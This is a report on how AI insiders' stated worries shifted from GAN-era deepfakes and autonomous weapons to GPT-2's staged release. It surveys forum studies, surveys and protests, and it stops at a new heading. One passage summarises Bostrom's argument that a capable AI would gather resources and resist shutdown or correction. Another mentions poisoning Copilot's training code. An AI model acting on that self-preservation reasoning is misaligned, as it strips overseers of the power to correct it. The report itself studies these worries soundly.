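# How technologists' stated worries about AI changed from GANs to AI agents, 2014 to 2026

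## Which communities, which sources, and what they can show

In 2014 the best AI image generators made small, blurry pictures of faces. By 2026 AI systems were writing and running software for hours with little supervision. This report traces what the people closest to AI said they feared each time it could do something new. Those people include insiders, meaning anyone who builds or researches AI systems at a company, at a university or in an open-source project, and the larger group of programmers who follow AI closely and try each release early. They argue in public and in writing, which leaves a dated record of their stated worries. A stated worry is a harm from AI that somebody named on a forum, in a letter or in answer to a survey.

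Stated worries are evidence of what people said, but what they did and what happened later need separate evidence. A programmer can call a coding tool a legal hazard and still use it, and a harm that nobody mentioned can still occur.

### The technologies

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in 2014. In a GAN, one neural network generates images while another learns to tell them from real photographs. The two train against each other until the generated images are hard to tell from real ones. By the end of 2018, GANs could generate faces that many people mistook for photographs.

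A language model learns to predict text, so it can also write text. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. In June 2021 GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code, previewed Copilot, which put a language model trained on code inside the programmer's editor.

Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into a picture step by step, usually guided by a text description. They became prominent in 2022. OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2 in April, Midjourney opened to the public in July, and Stable Diffusion followed in August with open weights. Anyone could download the numbers that make up the trained Stable Diffusion model and run or alter it.

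A chat assistant is a language model trained further to answer requests in conversation. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and the much stronger GPT-4 on 14 March 2023.

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions over many steps, such as running code or using websites, and receives the result of each action before producing the next. Hobbyists built crude agents in the spring of 2023. From 2024, companies sold agents as products, mainly for programming.

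### The communities

Hacker News is a link-sharing and discussion site that the startup investor Y Combinator has run since 2007. Programmers and startup founders make up much of its readership. *Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions* (2025) says researchers like it partly because members' votes, rather than a personal recommendation algorithm, bring AI projects to the front page.

r/MachineLearning is the Reddit forum for machine-learning engineers and researchers, with about 3.1 million members according to The Hive Index's *About r/MachineLearning*, an entry in a directory of online communities. The forum's own description sends beginners elsewhere, and sends talk of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things people can) to another forum, r/singularity. A shortage of posts there about runaway machines is therefore partly a matter of signposting.

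LessWrong, a forum founded by the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, has hosted discussion of worries about AI the longest. Its posts are long, moderators read every newcomer's first contribution, and established members' votes count for more. Of the 558 people who answered the forum's 2023 survey, a little over half worked in computing.

On GitHub, worries appear in bug reports, licence files and projects' rules for contributors. Hugging Face, a site where developers publish trained models, has similar threads. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) covers 38 models there, each with at least 50 threads. Across versions of Meta's Llama models, discussion stayed on access, licensing and getting the model to run. Stack Overflow is narrower still, because programmers post concrete questions and others answer them.

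Researchers at AI conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML can impose requirements on one another through the rules for submitting papers. Staff at laboratories such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic know about systems before the public does, but their employers' confidentiality rules and their own financial stake limit what they say. Their public warnings therefore come disproportionately from people who are leaving or who sign a letter together.

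The choice of forum affects which worries a researcher finds. *Security Concerns in Generative AI Coding Assistants* (Díaz Ferreyra, Gurupathi and colleagues, 2026) compared what people wrote about Copilot on three sites between June 2021 and March 2025. Hacker News users cited research papers and discussed deliberate attacks, such as seeding public code with flaws for the model to learn. Reddit users mixed technical criticism with ethics and personal anecdote. Stack Overflow users mostly fixed specific code problems and did not discuss whether Copilot violated open-source licences, a large topic on the other two sites. A study that used only Stack Overflow would therefore miss programmers' legal worries about Copilot.

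### Four kinds of evidence

A single thread can prove that someone raised a worry on a certain date, and it shows their wording and reasons. Finding out who spotted a problem early requires this kind of evidence. A thread proves little about how many people agreed, because readers who dismissed the worry without replying left no record.

Computer analysis of thousands of posts can show whether a topic's share of the conversation is growing or shrinking. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analyses 137,154 posts from a forum for ChatGPT's users, most of whom are not insiders. It treats a topic's frequency as a measure of what people found worth posting about, which is different from what they believe or do. Posts about programming with ChatGPT became rarer over the three years, most likely because the novelty wore off and programmers moved to specialised forums. A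 rare use can also draw many posts. By OpenAI's count, fewer than 2% of ChatGPT messages concern companionship or emotional matters, yet in the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30.5% of the forum's complaints about it involved emotional engagement. So when people post less about a worry, they may have stopped holding it, or they may just have tired of repeating it.

In a survey, everyone in a defined group is asked the same question, so the answers can be reported as a proportion of a known total, which is not possible with forum posts. But the people who respond may not represent the group, and the wording of a question can change the results substantially, as AI researchers' answers about extinction illustrate.

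Community rules and protests are actions that take effort. *AI Rules?* (2024) draws on a November 2024 crawl of Reddit, in which 4,251 of the 99,969 English-language forums with published rules, or roughly 4%, had a rule about the use of AI. A rule has a date and consequences for members. But a few moderators may write it for a million people, and a ban on AI-generated posts could come from concern for artists' incomes or from fatigue with spam. Protests are similarly limited because they show how strongly the participants feel but not what everyone else thinks.

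### How a program sorts posts into topics

Researchers usually find relevant posts by searching for keywords, which can return many irrelevant posts and miss relevant ones. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues searched 14,253 comments about Copilot for 266 security terms. On Stack Overflow the search returned about 300 comments. A researcher read them all and found that only 20 voiced a concern about security, privacy or trust. On Hacker News 170 of 390 did. The search returned 2,659 comments on Reddit, too many to read, so the team searched those again for the six words that had worked best on the other two sites, among them "leak", "trust" and "insecure". This second search missed Reddit comments that expressed the same concerns in different words.

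To group the remaining comments, the team used BERTopic, a program that researchers have also run on LessWrong posts. Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, describes the procedure:

1. A language model converts each post into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. A second algorithm shortens the lists. With hundreds of numbers per post, the nearest neighbour and the farthest one end up almost equally distant, which makes grouping unreliable.
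3. A clustering algorithm groups posts that lie close together and sets the strays aside.
4. The program joins all the posts in a cluster into one long text and scores each word in it. The score is tf × log(1 + A/f), where tf is how often the word occurs in that cluster, f is how often it occurs in all clusters together, and A is the average number of words per cluster.

The formula gives high scores to words that distinguish one cluster from the others. "The" is common in every cluster, so the logarithm shrinks its score, while "licence" scores high if it is much more common in one cluster than in the rest. The result is a list of words for each cluster, and a person still has to decide what the cluster is about. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues got 11 clusters and merged them by hand into four areas of concern. Grootendorst cautions that judging topics is subjective and treats the standard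 scores for topic quality as only a rough indication.

Checking is stricter when researchers fix their categories in advance. Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025), in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, classified 230,576 Reddit posts by whether they expressed trust in generative AI, distrust, both or neither. Five people labeled each of 2,690 sample posts, and the team trained programs on part of the sample and tested them on posts held back. The human readers agreed 77% of the time on average. They scored a middling 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team discarded posts on which no label won a majority, and all five readers agreed on only a quarter of the posts it kept. Discarding those posts is sensible for training, but it left the most ambiguous posts out of the test, and the full collection presumably contains many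 of them.

Many researchers now have a language model do the labelling. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the best models tested, about 31% of the conclusions differed from those that human labels supported, and the models missed real effects more often than they produced false ones. Stronger models made fewer such errors, so the figure for 2026 models may well be lower. The risk of a wrong conclusion was greatest near the threshold of statistical significance, where small shifts in forum opinion often fall. Using 100 human labels prevented false positives better than using 100,000 machine labels.

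Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues report near-perfect agreement between a researcher and ChatGPT, with kappas of 0.91 and 0.94, but the researcher first reconsidered each label on which the two differed. Those kappas are therefore much weaker evidence than they look, and probably weaker than the agreement of 0.42 among five people working independently.

### What distorts the record

Votes decide what most people see, and early luck affects votes. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (Stoddard, 2015) compared Hacker News stories that entered the main ranking on equal terms, with exactly three votes and within half an hour of submission. Those that happened to land on the first page finished with a median of 35 points, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third. Luck did not fully determine popularity, which tracked Stoddard's estimates of how stories would have fared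 with equal exposure better than expected. But a good warning posted at a busy hour could still easily go unnoticed.

Moderation matters at least as much. The Hacker News FAQ lists user flags, moderator action and software that demotes "overheated discussions" among the influences on rank. This complicates a history of worry, because an alarming AI release is likely to overheat a discussion. Users were already moderating posts at the start of the period. Altman (2014), in *An Update on Hacker News*, thanked members for six months of downvoting and flagging. Sam Altman was then president of Y Combinator and co-founded OpenAI a year later. According to the FAQ, the site's team is editorially independent and moderates less when Y Combinator or its startups are the topic. Outsiders can reconstruct some of the moderation. DeVault (2017), in *Analyzing HN moderation & censorship*, sampled the front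 page every five minutes and logged each change of title or status. Most large studies don't attempt this, and Dai and colleagues left out removed and deleted posts altogether.

A forum's membership also changes over time. The yearly gains that The Hive Index lists for r/MachineLearning imply that it grew from about 71,000 members at the end of 2016 to 3.1 million ten years later. *Better When It Was Smaller?* (Lin, Salehi and colleagues, 2017) gives some reason to doubt that the newcomers swamped the experts. The study used 45 million comments to follow ten Reddit forums through sudden growth, and found that votes dipped only briefly, complaints did not rise and each forum kept its own way of talking. But none of the ten was a technical forum. They covered books, television and landscape photographs, where a newcomer needs no training to fit in.

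The number of posts mentioning a worry can rise simply because people are talking more about AI. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) reports that monthly conversations about AI in online creative communities rose from 39 in April 2022 to over 900 by November, as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion spread. Mentions of nearly any worry would have multiplied in that time. A hypothetical forum might have 1,000 posts about AI in one year, 50 of which mention a certain worry, and 3,000 posts two years later, 90 of which mention it. The number of posts mentioning the worry would have grown by 80%, while their share fell from 5% to 3%. The count is the better measure of how much warning was on display, and the share is the better measure of how the forum divided its attention. The share can still mislead, because it falls when enthusiasts join, even if no worried member changes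 their mind.

Programs are poor at recognising jokes, and people sometimes miss them too. Among the concerns about tampering with Copilot's training data, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues quote a Hacker News user who imagined activists publishing stolen code under fake licences to pollute the model, and who added, "This could be terribly fun." The user may have been worried, joking or half-seriously suggesting it, but the researchers counted the comment as a security concern.

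Some studies also build into their method the assumption that new releases matter. Dai and colleagues let the trend for each topic bend only on the dates of twelve OpenAI releases, so any bend they found had to fall on a release. This makes the match between bends and releases somewhat weaker evidence that new capabilities cause new worries. They are open about this constraint and make no formal causal claim.

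Hindsight distorts which forum threads get remembered, because people keep linking to the ones that turned out right and ignore equally confident ones that came to nothing. Posts about relying on ChatGPT for therapy or companionship appeared on r/ChatGPT by March 2023, two years before the subject became a public controversy, and it would be easy to pick out a few and call them prophetic. Dai and colleagues took a fairer approach. They replayed the posts in date order through a monitoring program that could use only posts already on the forum at each date, and it first detected a significant rise in October 2024. But they designed the program afterward, knowing which trend it should detect, so it still needs to be tested on one they don't know about in advance.

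## 2014 to 2018: automated decisions, weapons and face-swapped video

Between 2014 and 2017, technologists who worried about AI mostly worried about machines making decisions that people used to make, and rarely mentioned forged images. In late 2017, an anonymous Reddit user began putting actresses' faces into pornographic videos with software that ran on a home computer.

### Superintelligence and weapons

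On LessWrong the central worry was superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the case in his book *Superintelligence* in July 2014, a month after Goodfellow and colleagues posted their paper on GANs. LessWrong members began working through the book together that September. Bostrom argued that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach if someone switches the system off. A very capable system would therefore tend to gather resources and resist correction whatever its goal, so its makers might get only one chance to choose the goal well.

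This argument did not depend on what AI could do in 2014, so members could discuss it in detail before any system existed to test it on. Critics could dismiss it for the same reason. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Autonomous weapons were a nearer prospect, and more AI researchers were willing to sign a public warning about them. At a large AI conference in Buenos Aires in July 2015, the AI professors Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh presented the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. The signers defined autonomous weapons as weapons that "select and engage targets without human intervention", such as armed quadcopters that hunt for people who meet set criteria. They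 excluded cruise missiles, and drones for which a person makes every targeting decision.

The signers' argument was mostly about cost. They thought such weapons were feasible within years rather than decades. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons would not need expensive materials that are hard to get, so once a major power began building them they would become cheap and common, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and eventually reach terrorists and dictators. The signers acknowledged the argument that replacing soldiers with machines would spare the owner's troops, but worried that it would also make it easier to go to war. They asked for a ban on offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control" and cited the treaties on chemical and biological weapons as precedents. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a ban on such cheap weapons would be hard to enforce. They also worried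 that a public backlash against AI weapons could hold back the rest of their field.

Tegmark (2015) announced in *Open letter on AI weapons* that over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people had signed the letter by its launch. The Future of Life Institute later counted 20,171 signers, of whom 2,981, about one in seven, were researchers.

In 2018 Google was supplying AI to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for interpreting video imagery, which could help improve the targeting of drone strikes. The New York Times' *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* reported that more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," they wrote. They asked Google to leave Maven and to publish a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare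 technology. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) reported that the number of signatories had passed 4,000.

Maven interpreted footage and did not attack anything, so it was not an autonomous weapon by the 2015 letter's definition. The staff objected more broadly to their employer helping with war at all. Outside supporters connected the two worries. Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, asked whether Google should contribute to programmes that advance their development, and passed on a report that more than a dozen employees had resigned over Maven. Resigning is a far greater sacrifice than signing a letter, so even a dozen resignations are strong evidence that some insiders meant what they said.

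The protest partly succeeded. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June 2018 it published a set of AI principles. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) had gathered academics' signatures in support of the staff for *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* (2018). A signer noted alongside the letter that Google had pledged in its principles not to develop AI weapons but said it would still work with the military. Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025.

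### Unfair decisions, and what 100,000 programmers thought

Software was also making less dramatic decisions about far more people, such as which job applicants passed an employer's screening. A model trained on past decisions learns their patterns, including any prejudice, and applies them to everyone it assesses. The *AI Now Report 2018*, by researchers at New York University's AI Now Institute, covered automated decisions in government, facial recognition and the limits of mathematical formulas for fairness.

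Experts with a more general interest in technology had similar concerns. In 2018 the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 979 of them whether advancing AI would leave most people better off by 2030, and 37% said it would not. That figure describes only the people who answered. According to *Elon's Imagining the Internet Center & Pew Research Center release new study*, most respondents had concerns, whether or not they were optimists. A recurring one was that people were losing control over their lives as digital systems took over decisions.

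Stack Overflow's annual survey provides a much larger sample of ordinary programmers. Over 100,000 of them took it in January 2018, according to Stack Overflow's *The 2018 Developer Survey Results are Live* (2018), and it included questions about AI for the first time. Respondents chose the most dangerous and the most exciting of four developments, which HackerNoon's *The biggest takeaways from StackOverflow's Developer Survey 2018* (2018) lists. Computer Weekly's *Coders feel responsible for impact of artificial intelligence on society* and Dice's *Artificial Intelligence Doesn't Scare Developers* together give the shares for three of the four. Each respondent picked one answer per question, so the rest must have picked the fourth, fairness.

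| Development | Most dangerous | Most exciting |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms making important decisions | 28.6% | 23.5% |
| AI surpassing human intelligence | 28.0% | 23.3% |
| Changing definitions of fairness in algorithmic and human decisions | 23.6% | 12.4% |
| Increasing automation of jobs | 19.8% | 40.8% |

In the last row, programmers who chose job automation as the most exciting development outnumbered those who chose it as the most dangerous by two to one. Dice misread this row as meaning that only 19.8% of developers considered job automation dangerous. Respondents could choose only one of the four developments, even if they feared all of them.

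Stack Overflow concluded that developers did not agree on the dangers of AI. In respondents' written comments, its staff found little serious worry about "Skynet", the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films, but many remarks about bias in automated decisions and about systems whose reasoning nobody could inspect. This seems slightly inconsistent with the 28% who chose AI surpassing human intelligence as the greatest danger. Perhaps ticking a box takes less conviction than writing a comment, or perhaps those respondents were thinking of something other than a war with machines.

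Nearly 73% of the developers surveyed were more excited about AI's possibilities than worried about its dangers, 19% were more worried than excited, and the remaining 8.2% had not given it much thought. According to Computer Weekly, data scientists and machine-learning specialists were the most concerned group of developers.

Respondents also said who should be primarily responsible for considering AI's effects on society:

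- the people creating the AI, 47.8%
- a government or other regulatory body, 27.9%
- prominent industry leaders, 16.6%
- nobody, 7.7%

Computer Weekly's article opens by giving the first figure as three-quarters, but its own numbers contradict that. Still, nearly two-thirds of respondents wanted someone inside the industry to take the lead. But when asked about unethical code in general, 57% held management ultimately responsible, according to HackerNoon. Most respondents did not build AI themselves, so they may have found it easier to assign responsibility to the programmers who did.

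In *Public Data Release of Stack Overflow's 2018 Developer Survey*, Silge (2018) reports 98,855 usable responses, 67,441 of them complete, and warns that they do not perfectly represent the world's developers. Underrepresented groups made up an even smaller share of respondents than of the workforce. According to HackerNoon, women were 6.6% of the professionals who responded.

None of the four options in Stack Overflow's survey concerned forged images or deliberate misuse, so the survey could not have detected a worry about either. It ran in the month that activity on r/deepfakes peaked.

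### From blurry faces to This Person Does Not Exist

The 2014 GAN paper lists only technical disadvantages. The main one was that the two networks had to improve at a similar pace. If the generator trained too long without the other network catching up, it could produce much the same image again and again. Goodfellow and colleagues generated handwritten digits, small grey faces and tiny colour pictures of objects. They proposed several extensions but did not discuss forgery. The omission is understandable given the quality of the pictures, and machine-learning researchers did not yet expect one another to write about social effects.

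Image quality then improved quickly. In October 2017 researchers at the chip company Nvidia published images of invented celebrity faces about a thousand pixels across. They trained both networks on tiny images first, then added finer detail in stages. Their next system followed in December 2018 and learned from 70,000 photographs of ordinary people.

In February 2019 Philip Wang, a software engineer at Uber, used that system to make This Person Does Not Exist, a website that showed a new invented face each time the page loaded. In a Facebook group about AI, Wang said that he had chosen faces because people notice them most, and that he was paying for the server himself to raise public awareness of the technology. He told the technology site Motherboard that most people did not understand how good AI would become at creating images.

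Wang responded to his worry by showing convincing fakes to as many people as possible. That can help people who have never seen one, but it does less for someone who is looking at a single profile picture and has no reason to be suspicious. In June 2019 the Associated Press reported on a LinkedIn account with connections in Washington policy circles whose owner did not seem to exist. Several experts thought a GAN had made the photograph.

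### The r/deepfakes forum

By then face-swapping had been a public problem for over a year. The early programs used networks simpler than GANs, which learned to compress and rebuild faces, so the danger depended little on the technique that was attracting most of the research attention. A Reddit user called "deepfakes" started the practice, and the forum r/deepfakes grew up around those videos. In January 2018 another member released an app that let people make them without programming. The forum had about 90,000 members when Reddit closed it on 7 February.

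Reddit previously had no rule written for this case. In a statement to VICE, reported in *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018), the company said it had split one policy into two, one on involuntary pornography and one on sexual content involving minors, and would ban communities that focused on either. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Bans AI-Created 'Deepfakes' Pornography Videos* (2018) described possible legal and ethical debates about privacy, fake news and copyright.

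Part of the forum survives in an archive. Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the Online Deepfake Community*, collected 1,256 threads from its last eight weeks and sorted them by hand after a topic-finding program gave muddled results. Almost half of the threads (49.2%) were about technical problems, and another 17.6% were requests, such as suggestions for whose face to use next. Only 27 threads, about 2%, were about ethics, but they averaged 31 comments each, compared with 8 for the technical ones, and drew ten times as many upvotes. Members did notice the ethical question, and their discussions of it were among the liveliest on the forum, but too many comments are missing to know what they concluded.

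A privately run successor forum opened eight days after the ban. Non-consensual pornography accounted for 98.5% of what people tried to commission there. In the 148 discussion threads that Timmerman and colleagues read, a vocal group of members thought that making sexual videos of people without their consent was wrong. Others replied that a video is not violence, that people had pasted faces onto bodies for decades, or that they would be flattered if somebody did it to them. Everyone who brought up fraud and deception was against it. Some worried about the victims, and others about the laws that fraud might provoke.

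Timmerman and colleagues call the ban a cautionary tale because Reddit removed the technical help along with the abusive videos, leaving people who only wanted to learn the technique little choice but to go to a site that existed for the abuse. Their figures also support a more favorable view of the ban. From 2020 to August 2021, the new forum averaged about 725 posts a month, 9.5% of the traffic on r/deepfakes at its peak. Posts are an imperfect measure of harm, because a few committed people can make many videos, but losing nine-tenths of the discussion probably kept many casual users away.

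### How developers justified their work

Google could leave Maven by not renewing a contract, but the volunteers who wrote open-source face-swapping software had no contract with their users, as *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) points out. The paper reports interviews with eleven people involved in one such project, including its leaders, a moderator and some of its users. All eleven were men. The researchers picked the project because it had taken a public stand against unethical uses, so its members were probably more scrupulous than most.

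Many began with the licence, which lets anyone use open-source software for any purpose. Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?* (2022) calls losing control over what others do with the software "kind of the point". The project's leaders treated the licence as limiting what they could do. One of them had helped to choose it but did not describe having had an alternative. By the time of the interviews the choice was effectively irreversible, because changing the licence would have required the agreement of many anonymous contributors.

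Another common argument was that deepfakes were inevitable. The original code was already everywhere and rival projects existed, so stopping work would only delay them. Leaders had considered a filter to block pornography, but anybody could remove it from the code, and they feared that users would move to an unfiltered, unmoderated copy of the software. This worry is reasonable for determined users but less convincing for everyone else. One interviewee also argued that most people who wanted to make such videos had no interest in how the software worked, so a built-in restriction would stop many of them even if good programmers could get around it.

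Several participants said tools are neutral and compared the project to Photoshop, or to a paint manufacturer whom nobody blames for an offensive painting. Some went further and argued, much as Wang did, that spreading deepfakes would protect people by teaching them not to believe everything they see. Others thought the results still looked too fake to fool anyone, although the project's leaders were working to make them more realistic.

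These last two arguments depend on the assumption that the harm lies in deceiving the viewer. Teaching the public to be sceptical doesn't help a woman whose face appears in a pornographic video without her consent, because she can suffer anxiety and lose work even if every viewer knows the video is fake.

The developers acted on some of their worries. They refused to give technical support for making pornography and banned people who asked for it, which one leader described as the best they could do. They were partly trying to protect the project's reputation. After the media associated it with non-consensual pornography, Google had dropped it from search results and GitHub had put its page behind a login. But one leader admitted that crash reports sometimes revealed pornographic uses, and that he tried not to read those details because the reports helped him fix bugs.

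### Political fakery and sexual abuse

In 2019 the detection company Deeptrace found that 96% of the deepfake videos online were non-consensual pornography, nearly all of it showing women. But Widder and colleagues cite research which found that public discussion focused more on people who might be fooled by deepfakes than on the women in the pornographic ones.

Reddit banned misleading deepfakes before the 2020 US presidential election, but said it had not come across many malicious ones of politicians. The Irish Times reported both in *Reddit bans misleading deepfakes ahead of US presidential election* and noted that pornographic deepfakes were the most common kind.

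Two studies of deepfake discussion on Reddit disagree about what users cared about, largely because they collected different posts. *From Laughter to Concern* (Nagaraj and Kiran, 2024) covers 4,015 posts and 93,775 comments from 2018 to February 2024 and excludes anything sexually explicit. Donald Trump was the most frequently deepfaked person in this collection. Early threads were about sharing tools and general unease, and later ones were more about regulation, cloned voices, detection and scams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Public Discourse and Content Trends in Turkish Reddit* (2024) covers 5,220 posts from October 2019 to August 2023 and does not exclude explicit material. Of those posts, 69.4% had sexual themes, 22% concerned politics and 8.6% gave technical guidance. The studies also differ in language and slightly in the years they cover, but the filter is the most obvious reason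 for the contrast, because excluding explicit material makes deepfakes look mainly like a problem for politicians and celebrities.

Nagaraj and Kiran also scored comments as positive, neutral or negative based on their wording. Negative comments rose after well-known cases of misuse, most clearly in January 2024, six years after the abuse began, when explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online. The score cannot separate anger at the technology from anger at the people who made the images, but the timing suggests that many Redditors reacted more to the abuse of a famous victim than to the ongoing abuse of less famous people.

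Other studies give little sign that consent was ever the main topic. In 2022 Dilrukshi Gamage and co-workers published an analysis of 6,638 Reddit posts from 2018 to 2021. They found concern about how believable deepfakes were, but described the conversation overall as favourable to deepfakes and supportive of a market in them. *Moral intuitions behind deepfake-related discussions in Reddit communities* (Gamage, Ravinthran and Sasahara, 2023) scored 101,869 posts with a dictionary that links words to moral themes, and judged the intuitions behind some posts questionable. Such a dictionary is imprecise, since people who condemn an abuse and people who excuse it use many of the same words. *Generating a Deepfake Frame*, a later text-mining study, found that public discussion of deepfakes was mainly about technology and entertainment, and that consent was a marginal topic.

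Even the people making the videos were less interested in politicians than in entertainers. On the successor forum, Timmerman and colleagues found collections of face images for 455 public figures. About 22% were politicians, executives, journalists or religious figures, whose faces might be useful for disinformation. Threads for this group averaged 720 views, compared with 1,246 for entertainers and athletes. Women made up 69% of the 455, and their threads had more than twice as many views as the men's.

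In 2018 the fear of political deepfakes was mostly a forecast, while the sexual abuse was already happening and anyone who visited the forum could see it. The fear did have some basis, as in 2022 somebody circulated a deepfake of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, during the war.

### The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the best-known forecast of the period, appeared two weeks after Reddit's ban. In it, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 co-authors from universities, OpenAI and civil-society groups considered how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI over the following five years. They reproduced a row of GAN faces from 2014 to 2017, the first a grey smudge and the last close to a photograph, to show how fast the technology was improving.

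"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) predicted that AI would change attacks in three ways. Existing attacks would take less work and so become more common. For example, a fraudster has to research a person to write them a convincing email, and if software did the research, he could target many more people. New attacks would become possible, such as imitating somebody's voice or steering a swarm of drones that no human team could control. Attacks in general would also become more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to trace.

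Their scenarios for politics included surveillance of dissidents, disinformation tailored to individual voters, and realistic fake videos of national leaders making inflammatory remarks. The Zelensky video fits the last scenario fairly well and appeared within the five years. The forecast about voices came true sooner. In 2019 an insurer reported that criminals had obtained about €220,000 from a British energy company, apparently by using software to imitate a chief executive's voice.

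Brundage and colleagues also asked AI researchers to think about misuse before publishing. They suggested that the field explore assessing the risks of some work in advance and sharing the most sensitive results with fewer people. This advice went against a strong habit of openness among both academic machine learning researchers and the face-swapping volunteers. Several of the co-authors worked at OpenAI, which put a version of the advice into practice a year later with GPT-2.

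## 2019: the argument over withholding GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but declined to publish the full version because it feared people would misuse it. AI researchers usually published their models, and many objected. Both sides made predictions specific enough to check against later events.

### What GPT-2 could do

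According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Reddit users had linked to these pages in posts that scored at least three points. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. A user typed an opening and GPT-2 continued it.

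In the best-known sample, OpenAI supplied two sentences about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and GPT-2 continued them as a news story. A former OpenAI intern, who had spent part of late 2016 searching an older model's output for a single plausible sentence, wrote in KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) of being shocked by how coherent the story was. It still had mistakes, such as giving the unicorns four horns, and OpenAI had picked its samples by hand. OpenAI said that GPT-2 produced something reasonable about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, did worse on technical ones, and sometimes described fires burning under water.

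GPT-2's test scores supported both the people who saw a breakthrough and those who saw a routine improvement. The LAMBADA test asks a model to supply the last word of a passage, which is hard to guess without following the whole passage. One way to score it is perplexity, where lower is better and a score of 10 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. GPT-2 lowered the record from 99 to 8.6, while people score about 1 or 2. But when OpenAI counted only how often the model's top guess was right, GPT-2 raised the record from 59% to 63%.

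### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI said it worried that people could use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing, and abusive or fake posts on social media. It released a much smaller model and withheld the full one, along with the training code and data. The phrase "too dangerous to release" soon appeared in headlines, but OpenAI's announcement did not use it. OpenAI described its decision as an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

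In May 2019, OpenAI began calling its approach "staged release." It would publish larger and larger versions of GPT-2, studying the effects of each before publishing the next.

| 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on misuse and a template contract for sharing models |
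| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

The final release came on 5 November (Synced, 2019). Between releases, OpenAI let researchers at four institutions study the larger models under contract. Partners had to show OpenAI their manuscripts 30 days before submitting them and get its written approval to publish, which it could refuse only on safety grounds (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). The restriction was fairly mild, but it meant that much of the evidence OpenAI cited for its release decisions came from people who needed its permission to publish.

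### The case for withholding

The most detailed public defence of OpenAI was *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), by Stanford student Eric Zelikman, in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. Zelikman worried mainly about astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. When the US Federal Communications Commission was considering repealing its net neutrality rules, it received a flood of fake comments supporting repeal, but the comments followed such similar templates that readers could spot them. Paying people to write varied comments avoids that problem but is slow and expensive. A language model could write any number of short, varied comments at almost no cost, and GPT-2's tendency to contradict itself over several paragraphs would hardly show in two sentences.

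The net neutrality case also weakens this argument. In 2021 New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments had been fake, and the people responsible had not needed a language model. Faking public consensus was already easy in 2019, though GPT-2 could make it harder to detect.

Some Hacker News users had the same worry. In the discussion of the February announcement, one predicted that reasonable-sounding gibberish would soon flood every forum. In November another argued that even the full GPT-2 was too weak for fake news, but that the smaller versions could already write the one- to three-sentence comments that make an opinion look popular. If so, staged release was badly suited to the misuse that Zelikman feared most, because OpenAI released the smaller models first on the assumption that larger ones were more dangerous.

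Zelikman also argued that researchers needed practice. He thought GPT-2 was a fairly low-stakes case that the field could use to work out rules before it built something more dangerous. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, made a similar point in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), saying that the field had no historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and so had to create some. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, did not think staged release had achieved much, because the model was so easy to replicate, but she saw value in the precedent.

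This seems to me the stronger argument, since it doesn't depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. But if the harm doesn't appear, practising in public may make people take the next warning less seriously.

### Could others copy it?

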